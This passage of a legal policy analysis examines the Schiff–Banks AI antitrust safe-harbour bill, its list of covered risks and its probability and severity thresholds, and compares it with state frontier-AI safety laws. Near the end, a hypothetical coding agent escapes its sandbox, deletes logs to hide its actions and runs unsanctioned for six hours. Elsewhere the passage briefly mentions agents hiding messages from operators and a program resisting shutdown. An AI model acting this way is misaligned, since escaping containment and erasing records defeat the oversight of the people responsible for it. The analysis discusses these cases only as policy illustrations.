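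The sponsors presented that grouping as a matter of national security. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) leads with Chinese espionage, and both senators' statements in it are about foreign theft. Its summary of the bill mentions loss of control last and does not mention autonomous improvement. Someone who read only the announcement would probably miss that the bill lets developers cooperate against a model that escapes control with no foreign government involved.

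### What the list leaves out

The list omits many of the harms people most often associate with AI. *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists disinformation, fraud, economic loss, employment discrimination, harassment, impersonation, extortion, copyright and similar infringements, and national security threats. The bill clearly addresses only national security threats. European Union rules go beyond the bill's list to include large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

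Some ordinary examples show where the bill's protection stops:

- Bias: two developers find that their models mark down older job applicants.
- Fraud: criminals use several companies' voice models to impersonate customers of a bank.
- Manipulation: a chatbot feeds voters invented stories, or encourages lonely users to depend on it.
- Model drift: a model becomes less accurate as the world moves away from the data on which its developer trained it.
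- False outputs, often called hallucinations: a model invents a court case or gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

None of these is a covered risk by itself, but the same harm can be covered if it has a different cause. If a medical model gives wrong doses because its training data was poor, the bill does not apply. If Russian intelligence could corrupt the data to produce the same doses, the model is vulnerable to unauthorised access for the benefit of a covered nation, and developers may cooperate to fix it. When developers first see the errors, they may not know which cause is responsible.

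Joint work can also involve listed and unlisted harms at once. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work equally well for making a pathogen and for writing a convincing scam email. The bill requires that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the companies' action serve other purposes. Two developers who set out to block the jailbreak because of the pathogen risk would probably be protected even if the fix also stopped the scam emails. Their defence would be much weaker if they spent half of a joint project studying scams.

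Leaving a harm off the list does not make cooperation against it illegal, and a court would probably accept a technical exchange about biased hiring models. But the bill does not bar courts from drawing conclusions from an omission, so a nervous lawyer might reason that if Congress thought sharing information about weapons needed an exemption, sharing information about fraud must be risky without one. The sponsors could easily add a sentence ruling out that inference.

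### A short security list or a broad safety one

In *Safety Haven*, an early paper, Duus (2024) proposed the broadest alternative, an antitrust "safe haven" for any research that contributes to "safe and beneficial" AI. She deliberately included work on ethics and governance as well as technical safety. She argued that many good-faith collaborations would probably run into trouble with antitrust regulators, and that a safe haven could end a race in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. The paper was a prize-winning course project, and Duus described it as exploratory and asked for more research on how such collaboration would affect competition.

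Her definition describes a benefit and does not require a danger, so researchers would not have to argue about whether a finding is grave enough. But companies can claim that almost any improvement to a commercial model makes it safer or more beneficial, so the definition would do little to separate safety research from joint product development.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, took up Duus's idea in comments to the Justice Department and the FTC in May. It wants a safe harbour that applies "broadly" to cybersecurity and to AI safety, including model drift and hallucinations. It argues that voluntary cooperation could reduce the need for heavy regulation. It also argues that safety and security are hard to separate, because an attacker who tampers with a model's data may cause drift or false outputs that a developer would otherwise treat as a quality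 problem. The Institute considers the agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement too narrow for AI because it concentrates on technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses. Developers now also want to discuss jailbreaks and poisoned data, according to a Frontier Model Forum paper that the Institute cites.

This proposal is less permissive than it sounds because the Institute adopts limits suggested by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. He would exclude from protection bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers. He would also exclude restraints unrelated to the joint project, unjustified rules that keep competitors out, and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. An agreement between rivals simply to hold back their models would normally fall under the first exclusion. The Institute would therefore let companies discuss almost any flaw but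 do relatively little about it together. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect discussion of fewer dangers, but companies could agree to delay a model because of one of them.

The Institute also proposes agency guidelines rather than a statute. If companies abused a broad definition, the agencies could rewrite it without going to Congress, and private plaintiffs could sue in the meantime. This makes a broad definition less dangerous, but it also makes the protection weaker. A reason to include hallucinations in guidelines therefore doesn't necessarily justify including them in the bill.

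Supporters of the short list say it is clearer. Just Security stresses that researchers need answers quickly and that lawyers currently have to study the facts of each proposed exchange. Six categories are easier to check than a general idea of safety. The advantage is modest, though, because lawyers would still have to decide, especially in the early cases, whether a hacking tool is an "offensive cyber weapon" and whether a user's control has "substantially" diminished.

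The political argument is stronger. The Banks press release quotes 16 organisations, including Google, the Heritage Foundation, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which seldom want the same AI law. Different items on the list seem to attract them. Heritage's statement is about Chinese espionage and distillation, Encode AI's adds loss of control, and an association of health organisations writes about patient safety. The AI Policy Network mentions autonomous improvement. The release doesn't measure opposition, because sponsors choose whom to quote, but it does show that an unusual mix of organisations can support the same list.

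Adding bias or disinformation would probably break up that group. Senator Paul's free-speech objection has already held up a long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity Act. A clause that let the largest AI developers agree on what counts as manipulation would invite the same objection to the AI bill.

A short list of covered risks also leaves less room for abuse, mainly because it omits harms that developers compete to prevent. Customers choose between models partly on accuracy, and a law firm will pay more for one that does not invent cases. If false outputs were a covered risk, developers could claim protection for agreeing on how accurate a model must be before any of them sells it, or for delaying more accurate models until everyone was ready. But few customers choose a model for its resistance to bioweapon requests, so a developer that invests heavily in it may gain little in the market.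 Cooperation is more valuable against harms like that, and customers lose less when rivals stop competing to prevent them.

That reasoning does not justify every omission. Fraudsters who impersonate bank customers can move from one company's model to another's, much as distillers can, and no developer sees the whole pattern. The case for exchanging technical warnings is therefore almost as good for this kind of fraud as for distillation. It is less clear that companies should be allowed to agree on a common response, such as refusing certain customers, because that could become a boycott. If Congress used one broad list of harms, it would probably want to protect only technical exchanges for many of the added ones. Felstead similarly proposes protecting development pauses, but only for "specific, narrowly-defined safety triggers".

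### A closed list or an open clause

The bill's list of covered risks is closed. American statutes usually introduce a complete definition with "means" and an incomplete one with "includes", and the bill uses "means". No catch-all phrase follows the six categories, and no official may add a seventh. Congress would have to amend the statute to cover a new kind of danger that falls outside the six.

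Congress has not yet updated the 2015 Act's definition of a cyber threat for AI. The original Act came 20 months after the agencies' policy statement, as Just Security notes, and nobody then had to deal with models that change every few months. Just Security cites the delay to argue that Congress should hurry, but the delay is also a reason to doubt that Congress could amend a closed list in time.

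An open clause might add "any comparable risk to national security or public safety" to the six categories. A developer that met a new kind of danger could then argue that the clause covered it, but it would have to do so in court, after cooperating, and would bear the burden of proof. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed ones, so nobody could be sure in advance which dangers qualified. The clause would do little for careful companies, and less careful ones could use it to defend agreements that the six categories plainly exclude.

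The closed list is also more flexible than it looks. The control category describes an effect on human oversight and does not specify how the AI produces it. If AI agents from different companies began to hide messages from their operators, developers could respond under that category even though nobody drafting the bill had thought of it. The word "potential" also lets developers act when a risk is uncertain. Just Security suggests that companies might want to coordinate to give the government more time with unreleased models than the 30 days in a recent executive order. They would not know what the government would find, but they could say that the extra time was for testing a model's potential to help with weapons.

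The dangers most clearly outside the list, such as manipulation, fraud and economic disruption, are already known. EPIC named most of them in the month the senators introduced the bill. An open clause would therefore do more to let courts consider known dangers that Congress had chosen not to include than to cover unknown ones.

Congress could instead let an official add a danger to those covered, after public notice and for a limited time. The pandemic law already does something similar by tying security countermeasures to officially identified threats. Companies would know before they acted whether a danger was covered, which they could not know under an open clause. The official might be slow or might give in to an industry that wanted protection from competition, so the power would be safer if it applied only to exchanges of information. With that limit, it seems a better way to handle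 unforeseen risks than an open clause.

### Where the bill stands

The bill appears to have made no formal progress since July. The legislation tracker PolicySoup shows that the Senate and House versions were each sent to their chamber's Judiciary Committee (*S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026; *H.R. 9914 (119th) Policy Lenses*, 2026). There was no known vote in either committee as of early December 2026.

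According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House had only one week in mid-September to act before leaving until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. That week Gold reported the attempt to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, but there is no sign yet that it succeeded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing to add chip export controls to the same bill in November. It may therefore still be possible to add the antitrust exemption.

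Unless it passes first, the Schiff–Banks bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill could survive that change because it has sponsors from both parties, but the new majority may want to reconsider its list of protected risks, which leaves out discrimination, fraud and manipulation.

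## How likely and how serious must the harm be?

A drafter who wanted one threshold for every danger might write "a reasonable probability of significant harm". This phrase is not in the Schiff–Banks bill, but it is a useful starting point because it combines a probability test with a severity test. A risk can easily pass one and fail the other. Some chatbot will almost certainly give somebody the wrong train time today, but that is not significant harm. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen could be one of the worst events in history, but it is much harder to say whether its probability is "reasonable".

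The phrase leaves open whether a risk must meet separate thresholds for probability and severity, or whether a very grave harm can make up for a low probability. It also does not specify which event must be probable, and that can matter more than the probability threshold.

### The bill has no single threshold

The word "potential" applies to every category in the U.S. Senate text and sets a very low probability threshold. Most categories also include additional wording.

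| Danger | Probability words, beyond "potential" | Severity words |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or use by a covered nation | None | "significant threat to the national security" |
| Weapons | None | None for casualties; the AI must "substantially facilitate" the weapon |
| Critical infrastructure | "reasonably likely" | "significant impact" on security or national public health or safety |
| Loss of human control | None | None for consequences; the AI must "substantially reduce" control |
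| Autonomous improvement | "substantial risk" of a danger above | Whatever that danger requires |
| Unauthorised access by anyone | "substantial risk" of a danger above | Whatever that danger requires |
| Unauthorised access for a covered nation | None | None |

In the weapons category, "substantially" refers to how much the AI helps, not how many people the weapon could hurt. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which are always serious, but it works less well for an "offensive cyber weapon", which could be a program that locks the computers of one shop. The control category has a similar gap, since an email-sorting program that resisted being switched off would seem to qualify even if the worst it could do was lose some messages.

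"Significant threat" is also ambiguous, because a threat can be significant for its likelihood or its severity. The phrase could set a threshold for either one or for a combination of the two.

The sponsors seem to have thought about some of these words. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, contains an earlier version of the bill. That version covered autonomous improvement that created a "reasonable risk" of another listed danger, whereas the July bill requires a "substantial risk". The June version already used "substantial risk" for unauthorised access, so the sponsors may have made the change only to make the two categories match. The June version also covered infrastructure failures that affected only "national economic security", but the July bill does not.

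### How courts have read similar words

Antitrust lawyers know the phrase "reasonable probability" from merger law. The Clayton Act bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two shoe companies. The Court said Congress had written "may be" because it was concerned with probabilities, not certainties. The government had to show a reasonable probability, not a mere possibility, that the merger would substantially lessen competition, but the Court did not attach a percentage to that standard.

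If an antitrust exemption required "a reasonable probability of significant harm", a judge would therefore probably demand more than the bill's "potential". *Brown Shoe* also shows that "may" does not always signal a low threshold. A court could in theory read the "may" in the 2015 cybersecurity Act just as strictly, though that would make little sense in a law meant to encourage early warnings.

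Securities law uses the word "material" for facts that matter to investors. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders who had sold their shares before a merger was announced sued the company for publicly denying that it was in merger talks when it was. Some courts had held that such talks became material only once the companies had agreed in principle on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh both the probability that the merger would happen and its magnitude for the company. A merger can be the most important event in a small company's life, so talks can be material while their success is still doubtful. The Court accepted that a bright-line rule would be easier to follow, but said it would always cover too much or too little.

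The fullest account of a sliding scale is in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency had found "a significant risk of harm", particularly to children in cities. Manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. Ethyl, which made lead additives, also argued that, at a minimum, the harm had to be "probable".

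The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It treated danger as depending on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could count as well as a large chance of a smaller one. It relied on an earlier case about the Reserve Mining Company, which had flushed asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. That was enough to establish a danger because cancer is so serious, but the company got a reasonable time to stop because of the doubt.

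The D.C. Circuit also assumed that Congress chooses its words carefully. It gave "will endanger" a different meaning from "adverse effect" elsewhere in the same Act, and it drew conclusions from a stricter House draft that Congress did not adopt. A court that read the Schiff–Banks bill this way would look for a difference between "reasonably likely" and "substantial risk". It might also infer from the June text that "substantial" requires more than "reasonable", although an amendment to another bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

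In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court insisted on a minimum level of risk. The Labor Department had lowered the workplace limit for benzene, which causes cancer at high exposures, from ten parts per million to one, partly because some workers might develop leukaemia at ten. The Court ruled that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so the Department had to find that workers faced a significant risk before lowering the limit.

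Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that if the odds were one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and Stevens mostly left the Department to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. No more than four of the nine justices supported any part of his opinion, so his examples carry less weight than a majority's would.

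None of these decisions concerned companies that wanted permission to cooperate. A low threshold in *Ethyl* and the Benzene case would have given the government more power to restrict business for the public's protection, whereas in an antitrust safe harbour it removes a restriction on business. The judges in *Ethyl* also deferred to an agency that had studied the evidence and taken several rounds of public comment. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a judge might set a higher threshold for "substantial risk" here than the environmental cases suggest.

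### Three invented risks

Much depends on how the two tests fit together, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose developers have identified three risks: a coding agent might delete customers' records (A), a model might help somebody make a pathogen (B), and a group of agents might disrupt hospital equipment (C). The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, which is roughly the average harm if the same situation arose many times.

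| Risk | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $5 million of damage | $1.5 million |
| B | 0.1% | 10,000 deaths | 10 deaths |
| C | 20% | 100 deaths | 20 deaths |

Suppose a statute requires both a probability of at least 10% and harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Only C qualifies, because A meets only the probability requirement and B meets only the harm requirement.

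Suppose the statute replaces both floors with a single floor of one expected death. B and C both qualify, but A still does not, because nobody dies. A rule that also counted financial losses would have to set a dollar value for each death. At $10 million, somewhat below the figures American regulators tend to use, A would count as 0.15 expected deaths and still would not qualify.

The separate floors exclude B, even though its expected death toll is half of C's and its worst outcome is a hundred times as bad. Congress could include B by lowering the probability floor to 0.1%, but that would also include a 0.1% chance of 51 deaths, or about 0.05 expected deaths.

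The single floor has the opposite weakness. A medical chatbot that was almost certain to kill two patients would meet it, so the safe harbour would extend to ordinary product defects. Developers should fix such a chatbot, but they can do so without a special antitrust rule for catastrophes.

The expected number of deaths also does not show how the deaths are distributed. If 10,000 workers each run a separate one-in-a-thousand risk, about ten will probably die. In B, 10,000 people each face the same odds, but they will either all die or all survive. Justice Stevens's odds applied to one person at a time, so they cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a floor of one expected death. A legislature mainly worried about catastrophes might reasonably treat B as worse.

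### The probability of what?

B's figure of 0.1% could come from three estimates. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that their model can guide somebody through making the pathogen, a 5% chance that somebody tries if it can, and a 4% chance that such an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%.

Whether B passes the 10% floor now depends on which event the statute measures. B passes if the event is the model having the capability, which has a 50% chance. It fails if the event is the model having the capability and somebody trying to use it (2.5%), or a successful attack (0.1%). Lawyers could therefore agree on these probabilities but disagree about whether the developers have a defence.

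Developers can test only the first of the three estimates, because the other two depend on the intentions and skill of strangers, about whom an AI company knows little. If testing confirms the capability, the probability of a successful attack doubles to 0.2%, and the expected toll rises to 20 deaths. No test result could bring the probability close to 10%, so requiring a 10% minimum probability of the final harm would exclude B even after the developers had proved that their model was dangerous.

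The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes a real case in which a model's capability was much clearer than the harm it might cause. Anthropic's own tests showed that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but nobody could have said with similar confidence how likely a particular catastrophic attack was.

The threshold in the Schiff–Banks bill depends mostly on capability. Under the weapons category, B would qualify if the model could substantially help with a biological weapon, whether or not anyone was likely to use it that way. This makes the bill much easier to apply than a statute that required forecasting the final harm. It also means that a threshold that sounds serious can cover a very unlikely disaster.

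The infrastructure category is more complicated because "reasonably likely" applies only to the second of two steps. The AI needs only the potential to cause a disruption, but the disruption must be reasonably likely to have a significant impact. A one-in-a-million failure that would black out a whole region could therefore qualify, while a daily fault that briefly dimmed the lights would not. The court in *Ethyl* drew a similar distinction. The industry relied on the word "likely" in a neighbouring section, but the court found that it applied to whether cars contributed to air pollution, not to whether the pollution was dangerous.

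Links between categories can weaken the test further. An intruder's access to a model might create a substantial risk of autonomous improvement, which might create a substantial risk of a weapon. The bill does not give "substantial" a number. If a court took it to mean 20%, then with two such links the test could cover a danger with a probability of only 4%.

### Over what period, and compared with what?

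A probability threshold must also specify the period it covers. If C's 20% chance is spread evenly over five years, it is about 4.4% in any one year, and C fails a 10% floor applied to a single year. If the statute instead used the cumulative probability, a danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year would pass the same floor in its eleventh year. The Schiff–Banks bill mentions no period, so a company seeking protection would choose a long one, and a plaintiff would choose a short one.

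OpenAI's charter includes a rare example of a trigger with both a probability and a period. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This concerns the chance of success, not harm, but a numerical risk threshold would face the same practical problem, which is that stating a number does not help much if nobody can measure it. Felstead points out that the charter gives no measurable criteria for judging when a project is close, or even which projects count as safety-conscious. In his longer paper, he asks how the parties would determine that the chance was better than even.

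The result also depends on what people could do without the new model. Suppose C's 20% would still be 15% without it, because of models that anyone can already download. The new model then adds only five percentage points, so C fails a 10% floor. C still passes the one-death rule because five additional deaths are expected.

"Substantially facilitate" may already imply this comparison, since help that anyone could get from a textbook is hardly substantial, but the bill does not say so. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, is more explicit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed SB 53 partly by exempting risks from information a model produces if people can already find substantially similar information in a public source other than a foundation model.

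The lead case shows that existing dangers can make a new one more important. Manufacturers argued that the EPA had to consider the lead from petrol by itself. The court let the agency consider it on top of the lead that people absorbed from food and old paint, because each additional dose brought them closer to poisoning. Existing AI tools usually make the danger from a new one less important, because an attacker who already has one good model gains little from a second.

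A strict comparison can fail when several developers are about to release similar models. Each developer could argue that its own model adds no risk because an attacker could use one of the others, even though the models together would create all of the danger. The comparison should therefore exclude unreleased models from the companies that want to cooperate.

An assessment of a model's added risk should account for the substitutes that would remain without it. Before banning a fuel additive, the EPA had to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. A court could similarly ask whether people denied a new model would simply use another. The answer may change within months. Just Security reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026. For a closed model with new hacking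 abilities, much of the added risk might therefore fall within the first few months after release.

### When nobody knows the odds

For some AI risks, experts disagree about how the harm would come about as well as how probable it is. This is often called deep uncertainty, and it affects several of the bill's categories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (in which AI repeatedly improves AI), or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The paper was commenting on a proposed federal framework that ties evaluation duties, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Under that framework, a government body would develop the measurements later, together with the companies it was measuring.

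The answer can be clear even when the odds are uncertain. Suppose experts agree on B's first two estimates but put the chance of a successful attempt anywhere from 0.4% to 40%. The overall probability then ranges from 0.01% to 1%, and the expected toll from 1 to 100 deaths. Throughout that range, B meets the one-death floor and falls well short of the 10% floor. But if one expert put the chance of a successful attempt at 0.04%, the expected toll would be a tenth of a death, and whether B met the one-death floor would depend on which expert the court believed.

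Congress could require a credible explanation of how the harm might happen instead of a probability estimate. The unproved medical theory in the Lake Superior case was an explanation of this kind. The explanation would need evidence for its main steps, such as a test in which the model gave accurate laboratory instructions that it was supposed to refuse.

*Synthetic futures and competition law* considers whether competition authorities should make more use of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of certainty should not prevent action against a serious threat. The principle can support arguments both for and against a safe harbour. A cautious legislator might want companies to cooperate before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, but might also fear what the largest developers would do with permission to coordinate. A more helpful test is whether a mistake could be corrected.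 If the statute allowed it, a court could end a collaboration that should not have been permitted, but no one could recall a pathogen after its release.

### A sliding scale or fixed floors?

A sliding scale protects better against rare catastrophes, which are a large part of the reason for having a safe harbour. A high minimum probability excludes most of them, and better evidence may never raise their estimated probability above that minimum. On this point, the reasoning in *Ethyl* is more persuasive than the case for a fixed percentage.

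Fixed floors should be more predictable. A former enforcer who disagreed with a 30% market share threshold in the merger guidelines still told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such "bright lines" were very helpful in advising clients. The competitor collaboration guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 used similar thresholds. Felstead explains that they offered a "safety zone" to competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another safety zone protected joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

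But those guidelines used quantities that companies could measure, such as market share, which a company can estimate from sales data. By contrast, two honest safety teams could look at the same model and put the chance of a disaster at 8% and 12%. If the floor were 10%, the company's legal position would depend on which team it asked.

A vague sliding scale is no better for the lawyer who has to approve a call. The weighing test in *Basic* was easier for companies to work with because they could usually say "no comment" when unsure. A developer can also stay silent, but a safe harbour is supposed to prevent that silence.

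A severity floor is easier to apply than a probability floor. A lawyer can tell that a pathogen could kill more than 50 people without knowing how likely anyone is to release it. Observable triggers would also help. The examples in Felstead are a newly identified vulnerability and an emergent dangerous capability, and a company can document either without predicting what other people will do.

A pure sliding scale is also easy to abuse. There are about 8 billion people, so a one-in-8-billion chance of human extinction comes to one expected death. Any company that could imagine a route to extinction could claim protection under the one-death rule. Just Security argues that the bill's other safeguards, such as the burden of proving good faith and the required internal controls, make abuse highly unlikely. Those safeguards would not solve this problem, because a company can sincerely believe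 in a far-fetched danger. Fixed floors are harder to abuse in this way, although a company could still pay a consultant to estimate 11% where the statute required 10%.

A statute could combine the two by setting a severity floor, requiring a credible route to harm of that size, and accepting a lower probability for graver harms. The severity floor would exclude ordinary product faults, and the credible route requirement would exclude far-fetched scenarios. With a floor of 50 deaths or $1 billion, this rule would exclude A and the faulty medical chatbot. It would admit C, and B if the developers had some evidence that their model could help make the pathogen.

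## Could the numerical thresholds in AI safety laws be borrowed?

The floor of 50 deaths or $1 billion comes from state law. California, New York and Illinois use almost exactly these figures to define the "catastrophic risk" that large frontier developers must assess and manage, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. A drafter could copy the figures into an antitrust safe harbour, but a high threshold that spares developers duties under the safety laws could deny them protection under the safe harbour.

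### How the safety laws define grave risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set the pattern for these thresholds. In the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" either to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. An attack that put 51 people in hospital and killed nobody could therefore qualify.

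The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Politics did much to shape the figures. CSIS reports that American bills generally used a threshold of 100 deaths until California's legislature cut it to 50 in the final text of SB 53. New York and Illinois followed California. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a damage threshold of $500 million. This history doesn't show that 50 deaths is the right threshold for a safety duty, let alone for antitrust law.

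The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to match California's definition nearly word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modelled on the California and New York laws.

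U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found two important differences from the state laws. The draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report, did not require actual harm.

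In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It restores the single-incident rule for catastrophic risk but keeps some incident triggers that require no harm. It also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

The European Union's AI Act has no casualty figure. It defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet the resulting duties. CSIS lists the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two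 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

| Law | Severity figure | Probability words | Causal link | Listed hazards | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "foreseeable and material risk" | "materially contribute"; single incident | Weapons help; cyberattack or serious crime without oversight; evading control | In force |
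| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As California | As California | As California | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | Much as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Largely as the states | Largely as the states | No single-incident rule | Largely as the states | Never introduced in full; its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
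| FRONTIER Act | As California | As California | As California | As California, plus cyber weapons | No known committee vote; lapses in early January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | None; a significant impact on the EU market | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Specific to the most capable models; can spread at scale | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and other societal risks | In force; the Code is voluntary |

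The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most operational duties in Illinois begin only by 2028.

### The case for copying them

The New York text already requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that later needed an antitrust defence could therefore produce documents it wrote before anyone sued.

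A shared definition would also spare safety teams from classifying each finding twice, once for the regulator and once for the antitrust lawyers. They would have to do so under the Schiff–Banks bill, which has no casualty or dollar figure. A developer could correctly find that a model poses a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" under the bill but no "catastrophic risk" under California law.

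The thresholds would also exclude minor cases. For instance, an email-sorting program that resists being switched off is very unlikely to injure more than 50 people.

### Why a high bar works differently in a safe harbour

In the state laws, computing power and revenue, not the casualty figure, determine which companies have to write a framework. The duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, both of which it can look up. The casualty figure of 50 defines which risks the developer must assess, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

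In a safe harbour, the casualty threshold would determine whether a company had a defence. Suppose a legislature raised the threshold from 50 to 100 to reduce paperwork, and a developer then found a danger that could kill 70 people. The developer would not have to report the danger under a safety law, but it would lose its protection for warning a competitor about it under a safe harbour with the same definition.

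The FRONTIER Act shows how much the right threshold depends on the legal consequences of meeting it. A developer would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody. It would also have to assess catastrophic risks, which must meet the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only for an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90.

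Borrowing from this bill would still require choosing among three thresholds. A phone call between two safety teams is more like an incident report than a suspension order. If a safe harbour used the strictest threshold, it would permit companies to share information only at about the point when the government could shut the model down.

### A near miss

Suppose a developer leaves a coding agent to repair some software overnight. The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment that is supposed to keep it off the internet. It escapes through a flaw in the sandbox and deletes the log entries that would have shown what it did. It then runs on a rented server for six hours until an engineer notices the bill and shuts it down. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is a few hundred dollars. Two competitors use the same sandbox software, and the developer wants to call them that morning.

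The agent evaded its developer's control, which easily meets one element of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer must also show a foreseeable and material risk that this will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Its engineers may well believe that a more capable agent could do that much harm in six hours, but this one only repaired some software. The defence might succeed if a court considered what future agents could do with the same flaw, but it would probably fail if the court considered only the agent that escaped, so a careful lawyer would not approve the call.

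SB 53's separate definition of a critical safety incident helps little. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, and deleting the logs might qualify as deception. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the 50-person threshold.

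Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control of such model" is enough to trigger reporting, even if nobody is injured. The developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Great American AI Act draft would have allowed 15 days. A safe harbour that used either text's incident triggers would therefore protect the call, provided that six hours on a rented server counted as a loss of control, a term the FRONTIER Act does not define.

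The reporting duty alone would not warn the competitors. The FRONTIER Act requires the official who receives the reports to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The official's first annual summary, which is anonymised, would go to Congress and the President by January 2028. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, but the text does not require it to alert other developers. The developer in the example could therefore have a legal duty to tell the government about the flaw but no clear legal protection for telling the two companies that most need to fix it.

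Incident triggers still don't cover the earliest warnings. If an engineer had found the flaw by reading the sandbox's code before any agent used it, nothing would have escaped, so there would be no incident to report under either text. The word "potential" in the Schiff–Banks bill would probably cover this discovery. This is also the best time to call the competitors, since they could repair their sandboxes before anything got out.

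A drafter could still use the incident triggers to add protection without limiting it. The safe harbour could automatically treat any event a developer must report under a safety law as a covered risk for information exchange, while other risks could qualify under the general definition. That would give the lawyer a quick answer in the clearest cases. It would also end the odd situation in which a company must report an event to an official but is unsure whether it may warn a competitor.

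### What else comes with the number

The casualty figure is part of a longer definition, and some of the other parts would cause trouble in a safe harbour.

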